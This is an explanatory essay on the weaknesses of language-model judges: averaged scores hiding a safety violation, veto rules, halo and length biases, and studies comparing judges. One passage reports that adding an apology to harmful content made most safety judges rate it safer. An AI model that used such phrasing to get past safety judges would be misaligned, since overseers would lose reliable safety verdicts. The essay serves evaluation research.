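Sometimes the judge reports the violation, but the software around it doesn't use the report. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The chatbot keeps a cart and should place an order only after the customer clearly confirms it. A judge graded each test conversation pass or fail on three criteria: whether the chatbot understood the customer's intent, sounded like the brand, and personalized the conversation. The judge could also note a suspected bug.

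The judge added a note to 125 of the 220 conversations but passed all 220. In 114 of the notes, it described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. It filed 113 of those under brand voice because none of the three criteria covered such problems. It also filed the problem under brand voice in a scenario where a customer mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and asks the chatbot to confirm the order anyway.

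The pass/fail decision never used the judge's scores or notes, so the results don't show that the judge dismissed 125 problems as minor. The software failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the chatbot hadn't replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the chatbot replied and the judge left a note.

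This is an ordinary mistake, but from outside it looks like a lenient judge. The obvious fix is to give the judge criteria for safety, confirmation and the state of the cart, and to make the pass/fail decision use them. Neither change works alone. Zhang, Wang and Lei recommend both but haven't tested them.

### How an average hides a failing criterion

Even if the judge records the violation under the right criterion and the decision uses its scores, the formula that combines the scores can still let the answer pass. Suppose a judge scores the fever answer from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, giving it 1 for safety because of the aspirin and 5 for everything else. The average is (9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6, so with a pass mark of 4 the answer passes despite getting the lowest possible score for safety.

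This is compensatory scoring, in which strength on one criterion can offset failure on another. A longer rubric makes the problem worse. If an answer scores 1 on one criterion and 5 on the rest, and all n criteria have equal weight, its average is 5 − 4/n. The aspirin answer averages 3.7 and fails under a rubric with three criteria, but it averages 4.8 under a more thorough one with 20.

Giving safety more than 25% of the total weight would make the aspirin answer fail, because the answer scores 5 − 4w when safety's share is w. But at most three criteria can each have that much weight, which is a problem for anyone who also wants to fail answers for dishonesty, false claims and breaches of privacy. A heavy weight also helps safe but mediocre answers. If safety counts for 30%, an answer with 5 for safety and 3.6 for everything else averages 4.02 and passes.

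### Counting errors and dividing by length

Another approach is to count errors and subtract points for each one. Translation companies and researchers have long done this with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error in a translation and rate its severity. *Preliminary Stage*, part of a guide to MQM, lists default penalties of 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a severe error, which other versions call critical.

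Adding up penalties gives longer texts lower scores for the same quality. If each minor error loses one point and a translator makes one every 100 words, a 900-word text loses nine points and a 100-word text loses one. Automated judges add to the problem by reporting errors that aren't there. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took professional translations into ten languages that they considered error-free and joined up to five consecutive passages together. The score should have stayed the same as the text grew. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, it fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100 between one passage and five, depending on the language. That scale deducts 4 points for a minor error, so the largest drop was about the same as the penalty for two minor errors.

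Dividing by length is a reasonable answer to this. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict errors relative to length, its bias against texts of more than three passages shrank. (They then multiplied its predictions by length to get back to ordinary error scores.) But if the final score stays divided by length, a long text can hide one grave error. *LQM* (2026), a variant of MQM, uses this formula:

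score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words))

*LQM* scores individual sentences, and its formula divides penalty points by word count. One critical error carries a 25-point penalty, so a 25-word sentence that contains one scores 0. Under the same formula, a text with one critical error would score 75 at 100 words and 95 at 500 words, and the 900-word fever answer would score 97.2. The fever answer would get the same score if it had 25 misplaced commas instead of the aspirin error.

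### Does one critical error fail a translation?

Under MQM's default penalties, a severe error doesn't automatically fail a text. It adds 25 points to the penalty total, and the evaluator compares the resulting score with a pass mark, so a long text could pass with an error that would fail a short one. Some users are stricter. Localazy's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a glossary page from a company that sells translation software, gives the penalty for a critical error as "25 or automatic fail", though a vendor's glossary is weak evidence about the standard itself.

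The European Parliament defines a critical error in a translation as one that "renders the content unfit for use or re-use", but its marking scheme handles such errors with a multiplier of 1,500, compared with 150 for a major error and 50 for a minor one. If the errors have equal weight, one critical error therefore gets the same penalty as ten major errors, and the multiplier alone doesn't guarantee that a text with either will fail.

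Researchers disagree about critical errors too. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of how people evaluate translations, dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on context. *MQM-APE* (2024) kept it and scored each segment between −25 and 0, so one critical error is enough for the worst possible score and works as a veto within the segment. But researchers typically average segment scores to rate a whole system, which lets good segments compensate for a critical error. If one of 40 sentences scores −25 and the others score 0, the average is −0.625, which is better than the −1 of a text with one minor error in every sentence.

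*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied two pass rules to three language models' translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. The first rule passed any translation that scored at least 87. The second did the same but failed any translation with a critical error. The choice of rule changed the result for six translations, which scored between 87 and 94 but each contained a critical error. In one passage, all three models made a critical error and their translations still averaged 89.5.

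### Letting one violation fail the answer

Under an any-violation rule, an answer passes the rubric only if its average is at least 4 and its score on every critical criterion is above that criterion's minimum. The aspirin answer recommends a dangerous drug and scored 1 for safety, so it fails the second condition despite its 4.6 average. Strengths can still offset weaknesses among the other criteria, which is usually what people want. For example, clear explanations can make up for a missing tip about fluids.

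It seems to matter whether the judge or ordinary software applies the rule. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developer tried to make the judge stricter by instructing it to cap the score when code had a known type of memory leak, but the judge could still score above the cap. It matched the reference score on 25 of the 54 code collections with the original rubric, 25 with caps for backend leaks, and 23 with caps for leaks in user interfaces.

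The paper proposes a method, still untested, in which one model would report only whether a defect is present and another would check that report against the code. A confirmed leak would then cap the robustness score at 2, however minor the models thought it was. This could also help with faults that a judge mistakes for strengths, because "Does this program discard errors without reporting them?" leaves less room for praise than "How good is the error handling?"

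Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, did test a related rule for choosing between several answers to a question. They explain the problem with a short chain of reasoning: Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup, the capital of Qatar is Dubai, so the capital of the host country is Dubai. The last step follows from the one before, so a judge that gives one score for quality may rate the chain highly even though any reference work would contradict it. (The capital is Doha.)

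Under this rule, the system selects the most common answer by default. The judge's preferred answer can replace it only if the preferred answer appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the common answer doesn't. If neither appears, the system can use a newly worked-out answer that does. The selection is non-compensatory because the judge's preference can't make up for missing evidence.

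On 300 questions that required combining facts from several documents, the most common answer was right 46 times, the judge's free choice 47 times and the new rule's choice 52 times. On a separate set of 30 questions, the figures were six, three and eight. These differences are small, and restraining the judge isn't the only possible reason for them. On the 30 questions, the rule departed from the most common answer eight times, and in four of those cases it gave a newly worked-out answer that the judge couldn't have chosen. The rule also beat the judge on arithmetic problems, 58.2% to 56.8%, but there it relied on checked calculations and didn't use the judge's preference. Requiring a word-for-word match also rejects correct answers that paraphrase the source.

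The same researchers built a veto into training and found no benefit. They scored each step of a chain on seven qualities. If logic or factual support fell below 0.5, the step received the lower of those two scores instead of a weighted average. Suppose the Dubai step scores 0.1 for factual support and 1 for everything else. The weighted average would be 0.82, and the veto reduces it to 0.1. But the training reward then averaged the steps, which weakened the veto, especially in long chains. A three-step chain with two perfect steps would get 0.7 for its reasoning, and a 40-step chain with 39 perfect steps would get 0.98. The experiment used a small model and noisy training runs, so averaging may not be why the veto didn't help.

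### Writing the reasons before the score

Whether the judge writes its score before or after its explanation can also matter, because each word a language model produces depends on the words before it. If the score comes first, the explanation can't change it and may just be a justification for it. If the explanation comes first, a sentence about the aspirin can influence the score.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, moving the explanation ahead of the score, without rewording the rubric, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 of 54 code collections (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). The original rubric had already matched 25. The average error fell from 0.72 points to 0.57. The study ran each version once and used models from a single family. Experts had scored only 15 of the 54 collections, and a model tuned to agree with them supplied the other reference scores.

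Having the judge reason before scoring takes almost no effort, so it's worth doing even on this evidence. It clearly isn't enough, because the judges in *RealMath-Eval* also did this, and Gemini still gave 11 out of 14 to an answer with an error it had just labeled major.

### When the veto is wrong

The main objection to an any-violation rule is that judges make mistakes, and under this rule a single mistake can decide the result. If a judge wrongly gives a perfect answer 1 for safety, the answer fails. If the scores for ten criteria are averaged instead, the answer's score falls only from 5 to 4.6 and it still passes. But because each score has little effect on the average, averaging also lets answers with real violations pass.

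Each added veto gives the judge another chance to fail a clean answer by mistake. If an answer must pass ten critical criteria, and the judge wrongly fails clean answers on each one 1% of the time, about 10% of clean answers will fail, assuming the mistakes are independent. Checking every sentence separately adds more chances for error.

Judges also make mistakes about what is serious. In one test from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a contract locked the customer in for 36 months with automatic renewal, which broke the company's rules, and also contained a stray semicolon. A contract-review system correctly flagged the lock-in, but the judge gave that review a failing grade because it hadn't flagged the semicolon.

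If every suspicion had counted as a veto, the judge would have failed 57% of the 220 coffee chatbot conversations, the share on which it left notes. When two people independently annotated a sample of 80 of the chatbot's test conversations, one found a fault in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). Each missed faults that the other caught, so the true rate is probably higher, but many of the judge's notes probably didn't justify a fail.

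A second check before a flag becomes a veto would remove some of these false alarms. In another set of conversations with the same chatbot, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a verifier then tried to refute each one. The verifier confirmed 85, refuted 22, and did neither for the other 40. The check adds fairly little work when violations are rare, because it applies only to flagged answers, but it can't catch a violation that the first judge never flagged.

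A veto also ignores how serious the harm is. It fails an answer that recommends half an adult aspirin just as it fails one that recommends a fatal overdose, and it treats one violation the same as five. That is acceptable for deciding what to show a parent, since none of these answers should get through. It works less well for training, because a model that improves from five violations to one would get no credit. Developers can keep some of the lost information by comparing answers on their worst violation first and on quality only when they tie. They could also cap scores by severity, with a maximum of 2 for the aspirin and 1 for the overdose. With either method, good writing elsewhere in the answer can't make up for the violation.

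Someone still has to decide which violations are critical, which may be the hardest part. The difficulty that led *Experts, Errors, and Context* to drop the critical level applies to the fever answer too, because the aspirin's danger depends on the patient's age. The false claim that most fevers are gone within twelve hours may deserve a large deduction rather than an automatic fail. People could reasonably disagree about the sales pitch for the thermometer. A short list of concrete violations, such as recommending a medicine that is unsafe at the patient's age, would limit false alarms, but an answer with a dangerous fault that isn't on the list could still pass with a 4.6.

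## Does good writing elsewhere in the answer raise the judge's view of the flawed part?

An any-violation rule fails the fever answer only if the judge gives it a low score for safety. Suppose the judge reads 39 clear, sensible sentences, forms a high opinion of the answer, and gives it 3 for safety when the aspirin deserves a 1. If the minimum is 2, the answer passes. This would be a halo effect, in which an overall impression changes the rating of a separate attribute. Language-model judges show signs of it, but nobody seems to have measured how much it raises the score when only one sentence is bad.

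### The halo effect in people

The psychologist Thorndike (1920) studied the ratings that military officers gave other men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He thought the correlations between these ratings were "too high and too even". (A correlation of 0 means two ratings are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.) For three of the raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Fit men may make slightly better leaders, but it's hard to see why they should be cleverer to nearly the same degree. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives a more extreme example from Thorndike's work. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, his ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character.

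Thorndike's figures can't show what caused the correlations, but an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson ran in 1977 could. They filmed two interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while students who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students were unaware of this influence. Those who saw the cold interview believed that his irritating traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made them find the traits irritating.

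Language models show a similar effect when they make decisions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models pairs of management problems that differed only in a detail meant to trigger a known human bias. In the halo test, all 20 models shifted in the expected direction, by an average of 0.34 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. A model that chose 6 on a seven-point scale in one version and 4 in the other would score 0.33. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were making business decisions rather than grading answers.

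### Why correlated scores don't prove a halo

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 fever answers for safety and clarity, and the two scores are correlated. The halo effect could cause this, but so could accurate grading. A chatbot good enough at medicine to avoid recommending aspirin probably also explains dehydration well, so answers that are good in one way tend to be good in others.

A better measure first removes the part of the scores that the text's overall quality explains. Essays in the ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, receive 0 to 200 points on each of five criteria, including grammar and argument. Suppose the scores from a panel of judges suggest that an essay deserves 120 points on each of those two. One judge gives it 160 on both, so the differences from the expected scores, called residuals, are +40 and +40. The same judge gives another essay with the same expected scores 80 on both,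 so its residuals are −40 and −40.

If this pattern continues over hundreds of essays, the judge's residuals for grammar and argument are highly correlated. Essay quality can't explain this correlation, because the calculation has already subtracted it, along with the judge's general harshness and the difficulty of each criterion. If the judge's generosity about grammar had no bearing on its generosity about argument, the residual correlation would be close to 0.

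This measure accounts for the most obvious innocent explanation, but it doesn't prove a halo effect. Two criteria may overlap, so that a misused word can fairly lower the score on both. A judge may also have noticed a real strength that the rest of the panel missed.

### Twelve judges and 977 essays

The most thorough use of this measure on automated judges is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026). In this audit, 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on the five ENEM criteria, three times each. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

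Before the adjustment for quality, the correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. The residual correlations averaged only 0.264, so most of what looks like halo in the raw scores probably comes from good essays being good in several ways. At that correlation, how far a judge over- or underscores an essay on one criterion explains roughly 7% of the variation in how far it does so on another.

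Residual correlation varied widely among the judges, from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A developer who compared only agreement with human scores would miss this difference, because Nova 2 Lite's total scores correlated with the human totals almost as strongly as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did (0.50 and 0.51).

These judges returned only scores because the audit capped each reply at 100 tokens. Judges that write out their reasons before scoring might show a stronger or weaker halo effect.

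### Why the comparison with people reversed

In the audit, Sunkavalli also asked whether automated judges have a stronger halo than trained people. Each Brazilian essay had only one set of human scores, with no record of who gave them. Sunkavalli therefore took the human baseline from two sets of American school essays in English, sets 7 and 8, in which two trained raters had scored each essay on several traits.

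The human raters had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8, or 0.148 when pooled. The automated judges' mean was 0.116 higher, just above the pre-registered margin of 0.10. By that test, the judges had a stronger halo effect than people, though only five of the 12 exceeded the margin individually.

But the judges and the people had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. After an independent review raised this problem, Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the American essays on the same traits as the human raters. (The provider had restricted access to the twelfth.) The result reversed:

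| | Judges' residual correlations | Human raters' residual correlations |
|---|---|---|
| First comparison (judges on Brazilian essays, people on American ones) | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.264 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Matched comparison, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Matched comparison, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge had a higher residual correlation than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. On set 7, no judge exceeded the less halo-prone rater either.

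The judges' figures changed little overall. Most of the reversal came from the human figures, which rose steeply even though the raters and traits were the same as before. The difference was in the estimate of each essay's quality, which came from the two human raters alone in the first comparison and from those two raters and 11 judges together in the matched comparison.

An example shows how this could raise the human figures. Suppose an essay deserves 10 on every trait. One rater likes it and gives it 14 on every trait, while the other gives it 10. If the two scores are averaged to estimate its quality, the estimate is 12, and the first rater's scores appear only 2 points too high. If 11 judges also give the essay 10, the average falls to 10.3 and the same scores appear 3.7 points too high on every trait, so the rater's halo looks larger even though the rater's scores haven't changed.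 The audit's statistical model is more complicated than an average, but it should behave similarly.

The first comparison was therefore probably unfair to the judges. Their residuals came from a panel of 13 (12 judges and the human score), which left nearly all of each judge's private impression in the measure. The human baseline had roughly half of the private impression removed.

The matched comparison may be unfair in the other direction. Judges supplied 11 of its 13 sets of scores, so if they all overrated polished essays in the same way, the calculation would count much of that shared mistake as essay quality and subtract it. There is some reason to worry about this, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that automated judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven datasets that used graded scales.

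Sunkavalli considers the question open until someone repeats the matched comparison as a pre-registered study. The audit's check was run after the first result was known, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that the opposite result might not have prompted one. For the fever answer, whether the judge has this weakness matters more than whether people share it. The audit suggests that many judges have it to some degree, but it contained no planted violations, so it can't be used to estimate how often a halo would hide one.

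### Does the judge keep its criteria apart?

Older judges clearly had trouble with this. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had judges compare various models' answers with those of a baseline model. The judges gave an overall preference and separate preferences for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, these were the average correlations with the overall score:

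| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The high figure for style compares whole models rather than individual answers, and models that write well may also be better in other ways. It also doesn't show whether good style raised the overall score or a good overall impression raised the score for style. The figure for safety could hardly have been as high, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores.

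In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the highest-scoring model and altered one important fact in each. The model's overall score fell by 13%. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the original answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claim, and the score fell by 96%.

A judge with those priorities would probably pass the answer despite the aspirin if the rest was pleasant to read. Still, the overall score may have fallen because the judge gave more weight to tone than to truth. The experiment would show a halo effect only if the sarcastic rewrite lowered the correctness score, since the facts were supposed to be the same. The judge was also GPT-4o mini, which is now well out of date.

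Newer judges still draw this complaint. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated grading in medicine, lists confusing presentation with substance among the judges' common failures.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

If a judge's scores affect one another, an obvious remedy is to ask for each score in a separate request. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory and was added after the pre-registered part of the study.

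The judge still read the entire essay for every request, so good writing elsewhere could affect its scores as before, but it could no longer see its own scores on the other criteria. Part of the halo in a single reply therefore seems to come from the scores the judge has already written. If a judge has given the fever answer 5 for clarity and 5 for completeness, a third 5 may be the most likely continuation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) offers some support for this. When researchers added details of an earlier evaluation, including its score, to prompts about 20 fixed texts, seven of eight judge models gave lower scores. In the one case where the researchers tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

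The evidence that reducing the halo effect makes scores more accurate is poor, although we would expect it to. Rao and Callison-Burch had three current low-cost models grade 1,021 texts from seven public benchmarks, which they divided into nine datasets. Each model graded the texts twice, once with the full rubric in a single request and once with a separate request for each criterion, giving 5,003 verdicts each time.

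| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the full rubric, compared with one criterion at a time | +1.5 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| The same, without the learner essays | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that changed when a sample of full-rubric requests was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
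| Cost of separate requests, relative to the full rubric | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

The method changed more verdicts than chance variation between runs would explain, but it made little difference to how many were right. The full rubric's small lead came mostly from one dataset of essays by learners of English, where it raised the accuracy of Luna and Gemini by about 6 points. Both models marked those essays too harshly, but less so when they saw all the criteria together. The full rubric lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to questions people had asked online, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on a set of assistant replies. On health advice from chatbots, the closest match to the fever answer, the method changed accuracy by half a point at most.

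Separating the criteria may still reduce the halo, because Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy against human labels, and people merge criteria too. In the set of assistant replies, human scores for correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. A judge that assessed correctness independently could lose accuracy for disagreeing with labels like these. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) also found that people evaluating chatbot answers often confused correctness with relevance or with support from sources. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass.

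A separate request about safety is still a sensible precaution when a missed violation could hurt someone. The extra cost is modest, because most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and it has to write something about each criterion either way. In this comparison, 4.9 times as many requests cost at most 1.8 times as much. But the judge would still read the aspirin sentence among 39 good ones, so a separate request can't remove any halo effect that comes from the answer itself.

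### When an apology makes a harmful answer look safer

Some phrases affect safety verdicts even when the harmful content stays the same. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, including child abuse material. One prompt asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The researchers copied a chatbot's answer and added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of the copy, leaving the tweets unchanged.

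The judges had to choose the safer version or call a tie. A tie was the correct verdict, because an apology doesn't make the tweets after it any less misleading. Nine of the 11 judges leaned towards the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for it was 97 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and GPT-4o's was 83. Cohere's Command R Plus was almost neutral, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

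Comparing two nearly identical texts probably exaggerates the effect, because the apology is the only difference between them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test, in which they had the judges compare answers from two models and added apologies to only one model's answers. The apologies changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. All 11 judges are now old, so their successors may do better.

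The researchers also tested something closer to a halo effect by adding a friendly closing line that offered further help. In the realistic test, this line changed how often a model won by no more than 2 points, while an apology, which usually accompanies a refusal, had a large effect. The judges seem to have treated the apology as a sign of safety because the two so often occur together. That is a narrower mistake than letting a good overall impression affect their view of everything else. But one friendly line is a weak test of the halo effect compared with 39 sentences of good advice.

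The fever answer could contain a similar signal. Suppose its second sentence said, "Always check with a pharmacist before giving a child any medicine." A judge might score the answer higher for safety, with some justification, since a parent who followed that advice would probably learn not to use the aspirin. The judge wouldn't have that justification if it raised the score for "Your child's safety comes first," because that phrase doesn't protect anyone.

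### A test that would isolate the halo

To test whether good writing elsewhere in the answer raises the judge's view of the aspirin sentence, researchers would have to keep that sentence and the answer's length fixed, change only the quality of the surrounding text, and ask the judge about that sentence alone. This would be like showing students the same instructor in a warm mood and a cold one.

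No published study seems to have done this with language-model judges, although one may exist under another name. Each of the studies above lacks part of it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the harmful text fixed, but their additions made the answer longer, and the judge gave a verdict on the whole answer. Feuer and colleagues rewrote every sentence, including any false ones. Sunkavalli didn't alter the essays. A format for the verdicts already exists in *JuICE*, where the judges assessed one sentence at a time with the rest of the answer visible.

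The test would need at least four versions of each answer. Two would have polished surroundings, and two would have the same advice in clumsy prose of the same length. Within each pair, one version would recommend aspirin and the other paracetamol. Suppose the judge flagged the following number of sentences in 100 answers of each kind:

| | Aspirin sentence flagged | Paracetamol sentence flagged |
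|---|---|---|
| Polished surroundings | 60 | 2 |
| Clumsy surroundings, if the judge detects more | 80 | 3 |
| Clumsy surroundings, if the judge is only more suspicious | 80 | 22 |

These invented numbers show why the paracetamol versions matter. Both clumsy rows would show halo effects, because the surrounding prose changed the verdict on an unchanged sentence. In the first, polished writing hides violations that the judge can otherwise recognize. In the second, clumsy writing makes the judge flag 20 more sentences of either kind, with or without a violation.

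The clumsy versions must not contain extra factual errors, because a careful reader who has found three mistakes in an answer has good reason to doubt the next sentence, and that doubt isn't a halo effect. The aspirin sentence might also stand out among clumsy sentences because it is better written. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test with a clumsy version of the aspirin sentence, for a total of eight versions of each answer.

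With 100 answers, that comes to 800 verdicts per judge. Sunkavalli's audit made about 110,000 requests for roughly $460, so at that rate they would cost about $3, or somewhat more if the judge wrote out its reasons. Most of the work would be getting people to confirm that each clumsy rewrite gives the same advice as the original.

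## Do judges reward length itself?

The halo test keeps every version of the fever answer at the same length because a judge might also give credit for length itself. Length bias is a preference for longer answers when their content doesn't justify it. Longer answers are often better. An answer that lists the signs of dehydration is more useful to a parent than one that leaves them out, so a judge should prefer it. But if an answer is 200 words longer only because it repeats that fevers are common and usually pass, preferring it is length bias.

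### Separating length from content

The most direct test is to pad an answer without adding information and ask the judge to compare the two versions, which should tie. The answer shouldn't contain a violation, because padding could also hide it. If researchers added 600 words to the aspirin answer, the aspirin would be a smaller share of the text, and a higher score might only mean that the judge had overlooked it.

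In the truncation test, researchers cut a thorough answer short instead of padding it, and the judge should prefer the complete version. This tests whether the judge notices missing content. It can't reveal length bias by itself, because a judge that counts words would also choose the complete version. A judge that calls every pair a tie would look unbiased on the padding test but fail this one.

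A third control adjusts for length statistically. AlpacaEval, a benchmark, ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's, so a chatbot might climb the ranking by writing more. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues proposed a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A simplified version of the formula is:

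log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer, and d is how much longer that answer is, in hundreds of words. The researcher fits a and b to the judge's verdicts, then sets d to 0 to get the adjusted win rate. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.2, and the chatbot typically writes 200 words more than the baseline. Its raw win rate is about 60%, but its adjusted win rate is 50%, so its whole lead is associated with the extra length.

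Adjusting for length reduces the reward for padding, but it doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If an answer's extra 200 words describe when to call an ambulance, the chatbot loses credit it deserved.

### From a large bias to a mixed picture

Early studies found a substantial bias toward longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites work from 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to this bias. By 2024, researchers had also found that reward models' scores rose with length, and that chatbots trained on those scores became wordier.

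Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, released between April 2024 and March 2026, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, which would account for about 0.01% of the variance. They recommend that developers stop treating length as a leading concern in ordinary pairwise comparisons, though they tested only one prompt and switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

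*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used padding and truncation instead. A model, instructed to elaborate without adding facts, expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 8 times, with 12 ties, would score +0.44. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length.

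All five of Soumik's judges were also in the larger study, so the choice of models can't explain the different results:

| Judge | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

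In the truncation test, each judge preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. The first three judges therefore detected missing content, though they also tended to favor padding.

### Why both results can hold

The two answers in each of Soumik's padded pairs were supposed to contain the same information, so they differed in little except length. The answers in an MT-Bench pair come from different models and also differ in accuracy, clarity and relevance. A judge might decide most MT-Bench pairs on those qualities and use length only when the answers are otherwise equal.

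Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 pairs one answer is clearly better, and the judge picks it regardless of length. The better answer is the longer one in half of those pairs. In the other 50 pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times, a net preference for longer answers of +0.44. Over all 1,000 pairs, it picks the longer answer 511 times and the shorter one 489 times, a net preference of only about +0.02.

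This explanation works best if closely matched pairs are rare. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's human labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, which suggests that about a third of the pairs are ties. If length decided a third of the pairs in this way, the net preference would be about +0.15. However, two answers that people rate as equal usually say different things, so the judge has more to compare than it does with a padded copy.

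A near-zero correlation also doesn't prove that a judge is fair. If the longer MT-Bench answers are better on average, a fair judge's verdicts should correlate positively with length, and a judge with no correlation might be penalizing length. The natural baseline would be the correlation between length and the human verdicts. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, so the differences among the 21 judges are noise.

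Soumik's figures also have weaknesses. Claude's −0.12 amounts to six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may have favored its style, although Llama favored the padding even more. Padding can also change what an answer claims, as Chen and colleagues found. Soumik corrected an earlier analysis that treated the first answer shown as the longer one, though it was longer in only 34 of the 50 pairs. One summary in the paper still says that all five judges preferred concise answers.

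Some of the apparent length bias in judging ordinary answers may be a preference for formatting, if longer answers tend to have more headings and bullet points. Soumik gave five judges the same content with and without such formatting, and four strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores of +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

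I don't think one number can describe the effect of length on all judges. Length probably has little effect on most verdicts between clearly different answers, but it can still decide close ones for some judges. The only evidence for the 2026 models in these two studies is the correlation, which is the less sensitive measure.

### Reward models that penalize length

Reward models show that a correction for length bias can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the wordier version.

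The researchers then applied a correction inside each reward model. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for the wordy correct answers and for the concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents wordiness. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, the correction is:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

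This removes the part of the representation that lies along p, and the reward model scores what is left. It requires no retraining.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer, before and after the correction:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
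| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
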